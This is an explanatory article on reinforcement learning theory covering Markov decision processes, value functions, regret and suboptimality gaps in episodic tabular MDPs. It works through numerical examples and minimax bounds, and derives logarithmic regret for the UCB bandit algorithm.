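# Suboptimality gaps in Markov decision processes and logarithmic regret

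## What are a Markov decision process, a value function and regret?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. Each decision brings an immediate reward and also influences, partly by chance, the situation in which the next decision is made. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied random sequences in which the next item depends only on the present one. Economists, ecologists and telecommunications engineers use MDPs, and they are the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards of its own actions. Theorists in this field often judge a learning method by its regret, which is how much less total reward the agent collects while learning than an agent that acts optimally from the start.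 How fast regret grows depends on the problem, and in particular on the suboptimality gap, the amount by which a wrong action is worse than the right one.

### Episodes, states and policies

Much of the theory of regret concerns the episodic tabular MDP. An MDP is tabular if its number of states S and number of actions A are finite and small enough for a learner to keep a table with one entry for each combination. The agent plays K episodes of H steps each, where H is called the horizon, so it takes T = HK steps in total. At step h of an episode, the agent sees its state s, chooses an action a, collects a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend on the current state, the action and possibly the step, but not on anything that happened earlier, which is the Markov property. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement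 Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the state is a patient's condition and the action is the choice of medication.

Papers make different assumptions about rewards. Chen and colleagues assume that rewards are deterministic and that the learner knows them in advance, so it only has to learn the transitions. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, let rewards be random with mean r(s, a), which the learner must also estimate. This difference matters less in long problems, because the transitions usually cause most of the difficulty.

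A policy π is a rule that picks an action (or a probability distribution over actions) for each state at each step. Even a small problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, too many to try one by one.

### Value functions and the Bellman equation

The value V^π_h(s) is the expected sum of rewards from step h to the end of the episode when the agent is in state s at step h and follows π. The action value Q^π_h(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a at step h and follows π from the next step on. Since each reward is at most 1, both values are at most H − h + 1, the number of steps left.

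Some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy from all states and steps at once. Its values are V*_h(s) and Q*_h(s, a), the best expected reward from step h onward, starting in s, and the same when the agent takes a first. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equations, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

```
Q*_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s' P_h(s' | s, a) · V*_{h+1}(s')
V*_h(s)    = max over a of Q*_h(s, a)
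V*_{H+1}(s) = 0
```

The top line splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the expected value of the next state. An agent that knows all the rewards and transitions can solve the equations by backward induction. It computes Q* and V* for the last step, where only the immediate reward counts, then uses those to compute the values for the step before, and so on back to step 1.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Let an episode have two steps, with states x and y, and let the agent begin in x. The action "stay" pays 0.5 and keeps the agent in x. The action "move" pays nothing and takes the agent to y with probability 0.8, and otherwise leaves it in x. At step 2 the best action pays 0.3 in x and 1 in y. So V*_2(x) = 0.3 and V*_2(y) = 1, and one step back:

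```
Q*_1(x, stay) = 0.5 + 0.3               = 0.80
Q*_1(x, move) = 0 + 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.86
```

Moving is optimal although it gives no immediate reward. An agent that stays and then acts optimally at step 2 gets 0.06 less expected reward than an optimal agent.

### Regret, and why a learner must explore

Backward induction needs the transition probabilities. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, draw the line between classical MDP theory and reinforcement learning at this point. In the classical theory the agent knows the environment and only has to plan, whereas a learner has to find out how the environment behaves by acting in it. A learner therefore makes mistakes, and regret adds up what they cost. If π_k is the policy that the agent plays in episode k, and s_1^k is the state in which that episode starts, then

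```
Regret(K) = Σ_{k=1..K} [ V*_1(s_1^k) − V^{π_k}_1(s_1^k) ]
```

The definition compares expected values rather than the rewards the agent happens to collect, so a lucky episode under a poor policy still adds to the regret. Every term lies between 0 and H, so regret cannot exceed HK. The average loss per episode stays constant if regret grows in proportion to K and goes to zero if regret grows more slowly. With regret of order √K, the average loss falls like 1/√K. A policy picked at random from the K policies played has that same expected loss, so a regret bound also gives a guarantee about finding a good policy.

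In the two-step example, an agent that always stays has a regret of 0.06K, or 60 after a thousand episodes. A learner can easily end up doing this. Suppose it knows everything except where "move" leads, and tries that action once. With probability 0.2 it remains in x, and from that one observation it estimates the value of moving as 0.3, against 0.8 for staying. If it always takes the action that looks best, it never moves again. Relying on current estimates in this way is called exploitation, and trying actions to improve the estimates is called exploration. Too much exploration also leads to linear regret, since an agent that kept alternating between the two actions would lose 0.03 per episode on average. A good learner has to try "move" often enough to trust its estimate, and then stop trying whichever action has turned out worse.

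A learner's regret depends heavily on how it explores. A common method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise takes a random one. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, recall that Q-learning, which updates a table of action values directly from experience, can have regret of at least order min{T, A^(H/2)} on some problems if it uses ε-greedy and its table starts at zero. With A = 4 actions and H = 20 steps, A^(H/2) is about a million. The usual explanation is that the reward may come only after one particular sequence of actions, which isolated random actions seldom complete. Jin and colleagues proved that Q-learning has regret of order √T, up to logarithms, if it adds a bonus to the value of actions it has tried only a few times.

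### The bandit as a special case

With a single state and H = 1, the MDP becomes a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler at a row of slot machines who must decide which arm to pull in each round. Rewards have to be random, because otherwise one pull of each arm would reveal the best one. V* is the mean reward of the best arm, Q*(a) is the mean reward of arm a, and regret is the sum of V* − Q*(a) over the arms chosen in the K pulls. The bandit already has the full trade-off between exploration and exploitation, but a pull does not change which arms are available next or their rewards. In a general MDP, an agent has to reach a remote state before it can learn about it, and an error in the estimates for a late step also distorts the estimates for all the steps before it.

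### Two conventions for the transitions

Some papers assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step of the episode (stationary, or time-homogeneous), and others let them change with the step, as the subscript in P_h allows. The choice affects every regret bound, because if transitions may change, the agent can't use what it learns about a state and action at step 3 to estimate the transitions for the same pair at step 7. It has to estimate HSA distributions instead of SA from the same amount of data, and the best achievable worst-case regret is larger by a factor of √H.

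| Transitions | Distributions to learn | Worst-case regret, K episodes | The same, T = HK steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | SA | √(H²SAK) | √(HSAT) |
| May change with the step | HSA | √(H³SAK) | √(H²SAT) |

We can get the lower row from the upper one by counting "state s at step h" as a separate state, which replaces S with HS.

The meaning of T also varies between papers. Simchowitz and Jamieson, like Jin and colleagues, use it for the total number of steps, while Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, use it for the number of episodes. So √(H²SAT) is the rate with changing transitions in Jin and colleagues, but the rate with unchanging transitions in Darwiche Domingues and colleagues. Converting published bounds to K before comparing them avoids this confusion.

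### The worst-case rate

The table lists minimax rates. A minimax rate is the best guarantee that one algorithm can give for all problems of a given size. When transitions may change with the step, this rate is of order √(H³SAK).

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues built a family of problems in which the agent starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then walks down a tree to one of roughly S leaves and takes one of A actions there. The action leads to a "good" state, which gives a reward of 1 per step in the last part of the episode, or to a "bad" state, which gives none. Each has probability 1/2, except that one combination of leaving time, leaf and action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε. This is a bandit with about HSA arms, in which a wrong choice loses about εH in expected reward. Distinguishing a probability of 1/2 from 1/2 + ε takes on the order of 1/ε²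 trials, so searching all the arms takes about HSA/ε² episodes. If ε is near √(HSA/K), K episodes are just too few to find the special arm, and the agent loses about εH in most of them, for a total regret of about K · H · √(HSA/K) = √(H³SAK). The full proof gives a lower bound of about √(H³SAK)/118 when K is at least HSA.

The regret lower bound in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is of order min{√(H³SAK), HK}. When the number of episodes K is below HSA, the second term is smaller, and any algorithm can lose a constant fraction of the total available reward.

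In 2017, Azar, Osband and Munos published UCBVI, an algorithm whose regret comes close to the lower bound. It estimates the transitions from past data, adds a bonus to each resulting action value, and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. Chen and colleagues give UCBVI's regret as √(H³SAK) plus a term of order S²AH³, omitting logarithmic factors. Those factors kept algorithms' regret bounds above the lower bound until October 2026, when Zamir, Boone and colleagues removed them from the leading term in *Closing the Log Gap*.

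They traced the surplus to the bonus. UCBVI and most of its successors choose it so large that, with high probability, no estimate ever falls below the true optimal value. When that guarantee fails, regret could be as high as HK, so the probability of failure has to shrink as K grows, and this puts a factor that grows with log K into every bonus. Zamir and colleagues used a bonus whose logarithm itself shrinks as the agent revisits a state and action. Their estimates can therefore drop below the true values, and a large part of the proof goes into showing that such shortfalls cost little in total. The expected regret of their algorithm is at most a constant times

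```
√(H³SAK) + H³S²A · (log K)²
```

For large K the first term dominates, and it matches the lower bound up to a constant. The second is a burn-in term, which dominates until the estimates become reliable. It stays above the first until K reaches about H³S³A(log K)⁴. For a modest problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, that is about 40 trillion episodes, even ignoring constants. The result therefore settles a question about regret in the limit of large K. Zamir and colleagues leave to future work a smaller burn-in term and the case where transitions are the same at every step.

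The minimax lower bound also concerns the hardest problem of each size, and that problem changes with K. In the construction of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, the advantage ε of the best choice shrinks like 1/√K, so for any K the difference is slightly too small for the agent to detect in time. In a real problem, the best action is better than the next by a fixed amount, so an agent that plays long enough will detect the difference and largely stop losing reward because of it. Simchowitz and Jamieson complain that minimax bounds "paint an overly pessimistic account" of how hard such problems are. A bound that reflects how easy a problem is would have to include some property of the problem that stays fixed as K grows. In the two-step example, the obvious candidate is the 0.06 that the agent loses when it stays.

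## What is a suboptimality gap, and which minimal gap is meant?

The 0.06 that the agent loses by staying in the two-step example is a suboptimality gap. Simchowitz and Jamieson define the gap of an action a in state s at step h as

```
Δ_h(s, a) = V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s, a)
```

They call it the stage-dependent gap, where a stage is a step. For staying in x at step 1, it is 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06. Because V*_h(s) is the largest of the values Q*_h(s, a), a gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the action is optimal. Like the values, a gap at step h is at most H − h + 1 if no reward exceeds 1.

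A gap combines an action's effect on the immediate reward with its effect on all later rewards. Staying gives 0.5 more immediate reward than moving right, but it leads to a position worth 0.3 at step 2 instead of 0.86 on average, so it loses 0.56 later. A small gap can therefore come from large differences in immediate and later reward that nearly cancel, and a learner then has to estimate both accurately to tell which action is better.

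Gaps have the same units as rewards, and papers scale rewards differently. Most let each reward lie between 0 and 1. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) only requires the total reward of an episode to be at most H, so a single step can have a reward of H. Other papers scale the total to at most 1. Dividing all rewards by H also divides all gaps by H, so a gap of 0.01 can be large in one paper and small in another.

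The gap also has other names. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2021) calls it the "value-function gap", and *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2021) calls it the "action gap". Much of reinforcement learning uses the advantage of an action, which is Q minus V. This quantity is never positive for the optimal policy (Wang and Nargund, 2021, lecture notes, *Statistical Foundation of Reinforcement Learning*), so the gap is the negative of the optimal advantage. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) calls this negated advantage the "disadvantage function". Some authors, including Tirinzoni and colleagues, loosely describe the gap as the advantage itself, without changing the sign.

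### The price of one mistake

The value Q*_h(s, a) assumes that the agent acts optimally after taking a. A gap is therefore the loss from making a mistake once, which can be much smaller than the loss from making it every time. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski et al., 2015) illustrates the difference with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. The problem has no last step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ < 1. In the good state, the agent can abstain, which gives no reward and changes nothing, or eat cake, which gives a reward of 1 but leads with probability 1/2 to a bad state that it can never leave. The bad state is just bad enough that eating once and then always abstaining lowers the expected total reward by a small amount ε, which is the gap of eating.

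An agent that eats at every opportunity loses ε the first time. With probability 1/2 it is still in the good state afterwards and does the same again, so its total loss L satisfies L = ε + (γ/2)L, or

```
L = ε / (1 − γ/2)
```

For γ = 0.9 this is about 1.8ε. The factor can be far larger when the agent acts very often. Bellemare and colleagues also simulated a bicycle whose rider chooses an action every hundredth of a second, so a successful ride typically takes 50,000 steps or more. Leaning the wrong way for one step and then correcting it has almost no effect on the ride, but an agent that keeps leaning the wrong way falls over. Fine time steps can thus make gaps very small even when good and bad policies lead to very different outcomes.

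### The environment's gap and the learner's estimates

V* and Q* depend only on the MDP's rewards and transitions, so the gaps are properties of the environment, whatever the learner's data or algorithm. The difference between two of a learner's estimates is another quantity, which changes with the data and can even have the wrong sign. In the two-step example, after the unlucky try of "move", the learner's estimate for staying was 0.5 higher than its estimate for moving, although moving is better by 0.06.

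The true gap determines how accurate the estimates have to be. The learner ranks an optimal action above a suboptimal one if its estimate for each is off by less than half the gap, which is 0.03 here.

Bellemare and colleagues tried to make this easier by modifying the learner's update rule. If an action leaves the agent in the same state, the new rule computes the action's value as if the agent will take it again. In the cake problem, this lowers the learner's value for eating from −ε to −ε/(1 − γ/2), which widens the gap between the two actions in the learner's table while abstaining remains the better one. In the bicycle simulation, the modified rule produced policies that balanced the bicycle and reached the goal after fewer rounds of computation than the standard rule did. The modification changed only the gap in the learner's table. The regret bounds of Simchowitz and Jamieson, and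 of the work that followed them, use the environment's gap V* − Q*, which stayed the same.

### The smallest positive gap

The minimal gap is the smallest strictly positive gap over all states, actions and steps:

```
Δ_min = min { Δ_h(s, a) : Δ_h(s, a) > 0 }
```

Every state has an optimal action at every step, and that action has gap zero, so a minimum over all actions would be zero for every MDP. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead minimises over the actions outside each state's optimal set, which gives the same quantity.

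Example A shows how to compute it. An episode has two steps, and only the second gives a reward. At the start, action a1 leads to state u and a2 leads to state w. In u, the mean reward is 0.9 for action b1 and 0.4 for b2. In w, it is 0.60 for b1 and 0.59 for b2. The rewards are random, so trying an action once doesn't reveal its mean.

Backward induction begins at step 2, where the values equal the rewards, so V*_2(u) = 0.9 and V*_2(w) = 0.60. At step 1, neither action gives a reward itself, so each has the value of the state it leads to. Hence Q*_1(start, a1) = 0.9 and Q*_1(start, a2) = 0.60, and V*_1(start) = 0.9.

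| Step | State | Action | Q* | V* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | a1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | start | a2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | u | b1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | u | b2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | w | b1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | w | b2 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The minimal gap is 0.01 and occurs in state w, which an optimal agent never visits. The smallest gap in the states that an optimal agent does visit is 0.3. An agent that reaches w has already lost 0.3 by going there, and its choice of action in w makes little further difference.

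Dann and colleagues illustrate this with driving. If a car runs a red light at a crowded intersection, it will crash, and steering can then only slightly change how bad the crash is. The gap between two ways of steering is tiny, but a good learner doesn't need to find out which is better, because it can learn in a few tries not to run the light. They conclude that Δ_min can make a problem look harder than it is, and propose a "return gap", which also counts the average loss already incurred on the way to a state and action.

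### Ties and near-ties

If several actions in a state are optimal, they all have gap zero and don't count towards the minimum. The smallest positive gap in that state is then the difference in value between the optimal actions and the best of the others, which is how *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (2020) defines the "optimality gap". A near-tie makes Δ_min very small, but an exact tie does not. For example, as the payment for b2 in w rises from 0.59 towards 0.60, Δ_min shrinks from 0.01 towards zero. At exactly 0.60 it jumps to 0.3, the smaller of the remaining positive gaps (0.3 and 0.5).

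This jump makes Δ_min an awkward measure of difficulty. A learner can't distinguish a difference of one billionth from an exact tie in any reasonable time, and it loses only one billionth per visit by choosing wrongly. Yet Δ_min, and every bound that contains 1/Δ_min, changes drastically between the two cases.

Some definitions compare actions within one state and give a gap of zero when two actions tie for best. Bellemare and colleagues define the action gap as the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Xu, Ma and Du (2021), in *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap*, pick one optimal action per state and define the "local minimal gap" as the smallest gap among all the other actions. Their global minimal gap counts only positive gaps. A paper that assumes a positive gap in every state may therefore be ruling out ties,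 whereas the assumption Δ_min > 0 allows them.

In a tabular MDP, the assumption Δ_min > 0 rules out almost nothing. There are finitely many gaps, so if any gap is positive, there is a smallest positive one. If none is, every policy is optimal and every algorithm has zero regret. Zhang, Xue and Zheng (2026), in *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning*, call such an MDP degenerate and exclude it. With infinitely many states, the gaps could come arbitrarily close to zero, so assuming a positive minimum would be a restriction.

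So for a tabular problem the size of Δ_min is what matters. Xu and colleagues mention tic-tac-toe, chess and some Atari games as having a substantial gap. In a board game, suppose the opponent always makes the same reply to a given position and the only reward is for the result, say 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Then every value is one of these three numbers, so every positive gap is at least 1/2. Problems with continuous rewards or a lot of chance have no such guarantee.

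### Gaps that change with the step

An action can be optimal early in an episode and suboptimal later. In example B, an episode again has two steps. In state x, the action "cash" gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, while "invest" gives no reward but leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at the next step. Some episodes begin in x, and others begin in a waiting state and reach x at step 2.

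At step 1, investing is worth 1 and cashing is worth 0.5. At step 2 there is no next step in which an investment could pay, so investing is worth 0 and cashing is still worth 0.5.

| Action in x | Gap at step 1 | Gap at step 2 | Δ(x, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cash | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| invest | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column holds the stage-independent gap, which Simchowitz and Jamieson define as the minimum over the steps:

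```
Δ(s, a) = min over h of Δ_h(s, a)
```

The stage-independent gap Δ(s, a) is positive only if a is suboptimal in s at every step. In example B, both actions in state x have a stage-independent gap of zero, although each has a gap of 0.5 at one of the steps. The minimal gap is 0.5 because Simchowitz and Jamieson take Δ_min over the positive stage-dependent gaps. If they took it over the positive values of Δ(s, a), state x would have no minimal gap, and neither action would appear suboptimal there.

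The analysis uses Δ(s, a) because the transitions are the same at every step, so the learner keeps one count of visits per state and action. The proof needs one number of visits that is enough at every step, and the smallest gap across steps gives a safe one. This choice is cautious, since a pair with gaps of 0.5 at nineteen steps and 0.01 at the twentieth has a stage-independent gap of 0.01.

If transitions may change with the step, the learner keeps a separate count for each step, and Δ_h(s, a) can be used directly. Dann and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, simplify the notation by assuming a layered MDP, in which each state can occur at only one step. Any episodic MDP can be put in this form by creating a separate copy of each state for each step, the same relabelling that converts the worst-case rates into each other. Example B then has two copies of x, each with one optimal action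 and one action with gap 0.5, and the distinction between the two kinds of gap disappears.

In some problems, the best action in a given state rarely changes with the step. Simchowitz and Jamieson give the example of a race car doing many laps around a track. The best action may depend on the step in the first and last laps, but in the laps between them it depends only on the state of the car. In such a problem, little is lost by using the stage-independent gap.

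### Optimal and suboptimal choices

Regret bounds treat right and wrong choices differently, so the literature has names for the two groups. Most papers sort triples of state, action and step:

- **Z_sub** contains the triples with Δ_h(s, a) > 0, the suboptimal choices.
- **Z_opt** contains the triples with Δ_h(s, a) = 0, the optimal choices.
- **Z_mul** contains the optimal triples at states and steps with more than one optimal action. Xu and colleagues introduced it.

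Z_mul includes all the tied optimal actions of a state, not just the surplus ones. In example A, Z_sub and Z_opt have three triples each and Z_mul is empty. If b2 in w also gave a reward of 0.60, Z_sub would have two triples, Z_opt would have four, and Z_mul would contain the two in w. This change would also raise Δ_min from 0.01 to 0.3.

Simchowitz and Jamieson use the same symbols for sets of state-action pairs, without the step. Their Z_opt contains (s, a) if a is optimal in s at some step, and Z_sub contains the pairs that are suboptimal at every step. In example B, both (x, cash) and (x, invest) belong to Z_opt under this definition, and x contributes nothing to Z_sub. Under the definition with triples, x contributes two triples to each set. A bound in terms of |Z_opt| can therefore mean different things in different papers.

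The sizes of these sets multiply 1/Δ_min in several regret bounds. Every state has at least one optimal action at every step, so Z_opt, as a set of triples, has at least HS elements and at most HSA. If Z_opt is instead a set of state-action pairs, it has at most HS elements when the optimal action is always unique, and exactly S when that action is also the same at every step, as it nearly is for the race car. Z_mul can be much smaller, and is empty if every state has a unique optimal action, which Xu and colleagues assume for some of their results. States with a unique optimal action account for at most HS triples, so |Z_opt| is at most |Z_mul| + HS.

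Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, define a finer version of the minimal gap, Δ_min,h, as the smallest positive gap at step h. In example A, Δ_min,1 = 0.3 and Δ_min,2 = 0.01. The overall Δ_min is the smallest of these. If all actions are equally good at some step, they set Δ_min,h to infinity. Since the gaps appear in the denominators of regret bounds, such a step then adds nothing to the bound.

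The same three researchers distinguish coarse-grained from fine-grained bounds in their 2026 paper. A coarse-grained bound contains Δ_min as its only gap, so it uses 0.01 for all three wrong choices in example A. A fine-grained bound uses the individual gaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.01, and may also contain Δ_min.

### Gaps between whole policies

All the gaps above compare single actions. Tirinzoni and colleagues also define the policy gap, which is the expected reward per episode that a policy π loses compared with an optimal one:

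```
Γ(π) = V*_1(s_1) − V^π_1(s_1)
```

If the starting state s_1 is random, Γ(π) is the average over its distribution. Example A has eight deterministic policies, because the agent has two actions in each of three states. They behave in only four different ways, because the agent visits only one of u and w and never uses its choice for the other.

| Behaviour | Expected reward | Policy gap | Action gaps along the way |
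|---|---|---|---|
| a1, then b1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 + 0 |
| a1, then b2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 + 0.50 |
| a2, then b1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0 |
| a2, then b2 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.30 + 0.01 |

In each row, the policy gap is the sum of the gaps of the actions taken. With random transitions, it is the expected sum. This identity also links gaps to regret, and it explains why only 200 action gaps determine the policy gaps of all 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies in the small problem.

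Two of the eight policies have a policy gap of zero. One takes the best action in every state, and Tirinzoni and colleagues call such a policy Bellman-optimal. The other goes to u and takes b1 there, but would wrongly take b2 if it were ever in w. It is still return-optimal, meaning that no policy collects more reward. Regret is the sum of the policy gaps of the policies played, so the wrong choice in w adds nothing to the regret.

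The smallest positive policy gap in example A is 0.3, while the minimal action gap is 0.01. The smallest positive policy gap can also be below the minimal action gap. Suppose that a1 leads to u with probability 0.99 and to w with probability 0.01. A policy that is optimal everywhere except in w then loses 0.01 only in the one episode in a hundred, on average, that reaches w. Its policy gap is 0.01 · 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than Δ_min, which is still 0.01. If transitions are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, no positive policy gap can be smaller than Δ_min, because each one is an unweighted sum of action gaps with at least one positive term.

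"The gap" in a theorem may therefore mean either kind. Chen, Zhou and colleagues note that work on non-episodic problems usually defines gaps between policies, while work on episodic tabular MDPs mostly uses action gaps. In the episodic tabular literature, an unqualified "minimal gap" nearly always means Δ_min, the smallest positive Δ_h(s, a).

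## Why does a fixed gap make regret logarithmic?

A gap is the expected reward lost by taking one wrong action, and regret is the sum of these losses over all the wrong actions a learner takes. This identity is exact and holds for every algorithm in every episodic MDP. If the gaps stay fixed as K grows, regret grows in proportion to the number of wrong actions, and a good learner takes only about ln K of them. The logarithm comes from a statistical argument that is simplest to derive for bandits.

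### A policy's loss is the sum of the gaps it meets

Let L_h(s) = V*_h(s) − V^π_h(s) be the expected reward that a policy π loses from step h onward when the agent is in state s. If π takes action a there, adding and subtracting Q*_h(s, a) splits the loss into two parts:

```
L_h(s) = [ V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s, a) ] + [ Q*_h(s, a) − Q^π_h(s, a) ]
```

The first bracket is the gap Δ_h(s, a). The two values in the second bracket contain the same immediate reward and the same transition probabilities, so by Bellman's equation they differ only in what the agent can expect from the next state on:

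```
L_h(s) = Δ_h(s, a) + Σ_s' P_h(s' | s, a) · L_{h+1}(s')
```

The loss at the next state splits in the same way, and so does the one after it. Repeating the substitution up to the end of the episode, where L_{H+1} = 0, gives

```
V*_1(s_1) − V^π_1(s_1) = E_π [ Δ_1(s_1, a_1) + Δ_2(s_2, a_2) + … + Δ_H(s_H, a_H) ]
```

where E_π is the average over episodes played with π. No mistake counts twice. A gap assumes optimal play afterwards, so it contains none of the cost of later mistakes, which appears in the later terms. The loss of ε/(1 − γ/2) in the cake problem is a sum of the same kind, in which every bite costs ε and later bites count for less because of the discount and the risk of having already reached the bad state.

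For the policy in example A that takes a2 and then b2, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.31, which matches its policy gap.

The identity also holds when transitions are random. Suppose again that a1 leads to u with probability 0.99 and to w with probability 0.01, and that a policy takes a1 and then b2 in either state. The best policy earns 0.99 · 0.9 + 0.01 · 0.6 = 0.897, and this policy earns 0.99 · 0.4 + 0.01 · 0.59 = 0.4019, so it loses 0.4951. The expected gap is 0 at step 1 and 0.99 · 0.5 + 0.01 · 0.01 = 0.4951 at step 2.

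Regret is the sum of these losses over K episodes. Let N_h(s, a) be the number of episodes in which the learner takes a in s at step h. Grouping the gaps by state, action and step gives

```
E[Regret(K)] = Σ_{s,a,h} Δ_h(s, a) · E[N_h(s, a)]
```

Zhang and colleagues prove this formula for any learning algorithm. The policy in episode k depends on random data from earlier episodes, but once those data are fixed, it is an ordinary policy, however the learner chose it, so the formula applies. We can then average over the data.

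If a learner in the original example A takes, on average, a2 at the start 100 times, b2 in u 40 times and b2 in w 50 times, its expected regret is 0.3 · 100 + 0.5 · 40 + 0.01 · 50 = 50.5. Optimal actions have gap zero, so they add nothing to the regret.

Every positive gap lies between Δ_min and H, so expected regret is at least Δ_min times and at most H times the expected number of wrong choices. For a fixed MDP, expected regret and this number grow at the same rate. To prove logarithmic regret, it is enough to show that the learner takes each suboptimal action only about ln K times.

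### How often a learner pulls a wrong arm

In a bandit with A arms and K pulls, the identity becomes a sum over arms of Δ(a) times the expected number of pulls of a. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, keeps the number of wrong pulls small. The learner pulls each arm once, and from then on it always pulls the arm with the highest index, where an arm's index after n pulls is

```
index = average reward so far + √(2 ln K / n)
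```

The second term is the bonus. An arm can have a high index because its past rewards were high or because the learner has rarely tried it.

The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is too high by b or more is at most exp(−2nb²), and the same bound holds for an average that is too low. With b = √(2 ln K / n), the bound is exp(−4 ln K) = K⁻⁴.

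Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed number of pulls n, but here n depends on the rewards. For example, a learner may drop an arm after a bad start, and the rewards it has seen from that arm are then no longer a fair sample. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, avoids this problem by imagining a tape of K rewards for each arm, drawn in advance, from which the learner reads the next entry at each pull. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the first n entries of a tape for every fixed n. There are A arms, at most K values of n and two directions of error, so the probability that any average is ever off by more than its bonus is at most 2AK · K⁻⁴. If A is at most K, this is at most 2/K². Slivkins calls the event that every average stays within its bonus the clean event.

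Now suppose that the clean event holds, and that the learner pulls a wrong arm a after n earlier pulls of it. Let μ(a) be the mean reward of that arm and μ* the mean of the best arm. Then

```
μ* ≤ index of best arm       (its average is too low by at most its bonus)
   ≤ index of a              (the learner chose a)
   ≤ μ(a) + 2·√(2 ln K / n)  (its average is too high by at most its bonus)
```

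So the gap Δ = μ* − μ(a) is at most 2√(2 ln K / n), which rearranges to

```
n ≤ 8 ln K / Δ²
```

Once the learner has pulled a more often than this, the arm's bonus is below half the gap, its index stays below μ*, and the learner never pulls it again. Each wrong pull costs Δ, so the arm adds at most 8 ln K / Δ to the regret, plus Δ for the last pull. If the clean event fails, regret is at most K, but the probability of failure is at most 2/K², so this case adds no more than 2/K on average. Altogether,

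```
E[Regret(K)] ≤ Σ_{a: Δ(a) > 0} [ 8 ln K / Δ(a) + Δ(a) ] + 2/K
```

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved a bound with the same leading term. Their index uses the logarithm of the current round instead of ln K, so the learner doesn't need to know in advance how long it will play. This change adds only a small constant, at most 3.3 times the sum of the gaps.

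The bandit argument works because an arm's overestimate depends only on that arm's pulls. In an MDP, the estimate for an action also includes overestimates for later states, so the proof needs two more tools, surpluses and clipping.

### Why one power of the gap cancels

The number of wrong pulls is proportional to 1/Δ², but the regret is proportional only to 1/Δ. Random error in an average of n rewards shrinks like 1/√n, so the learner needs about 1/Δ² rewards to detect a difference of Δ. Each wrong pull adds only Δ to the regret. If the gap halves, the learner needs four times as many pulls, each adding half as much regret, so the total regret doubles.

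When a learner only has to name the best arm and its rewards along the way don't matter, each round spent on a wrong arm counts in full, however small that arm's gap. The lecture notes *Bandit theory, part I* (2016) give the number of rounds needed for this task as about the sum of 1/Δ(a)² over the wrong arms.

The table shows the bounds for one wrong arm with Δ = 0.1, next to √K.

| K | Wrong pulls, at most | Regret, at most | √K |
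|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 7,368 | 737 | 100 |
| 10⁶ | 11,052 | 1,105 | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ | 14,737 | 1,474 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 18,421 | 1,842 | 100,000 |

The bound on regret rises by about 368 each time K grows a hundredfold, while √K grows tenfold. At K = 10⁸ the learner pulls the wrong arm in fewer than 0.015% of rounds. At K = 10⁴ the bound is of little use, since a learner that always pulled the wrong arm would have a regret of only 1,000.

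### A fixed gap is not enough by itself

A UCB learner finds out from its rewards when it can stop trying an arm, without being given the gap. Many simpler learners can't do this. The ε-greedy rule with a constant ε keeps pulling random arms forever, so its regret grows linearly whatever the gaps are. Auer and colleagues let ε shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round, and proved a logarithmic bound for this version. The expected number of random pulls over K rounds then grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is about ln K. Their proof requires a known lower bound on the smallest gap, which sets how much the learner explores. In their simulations, the rule did very well when tuned to the problem, but its performance degraded quickly when it wasn't.

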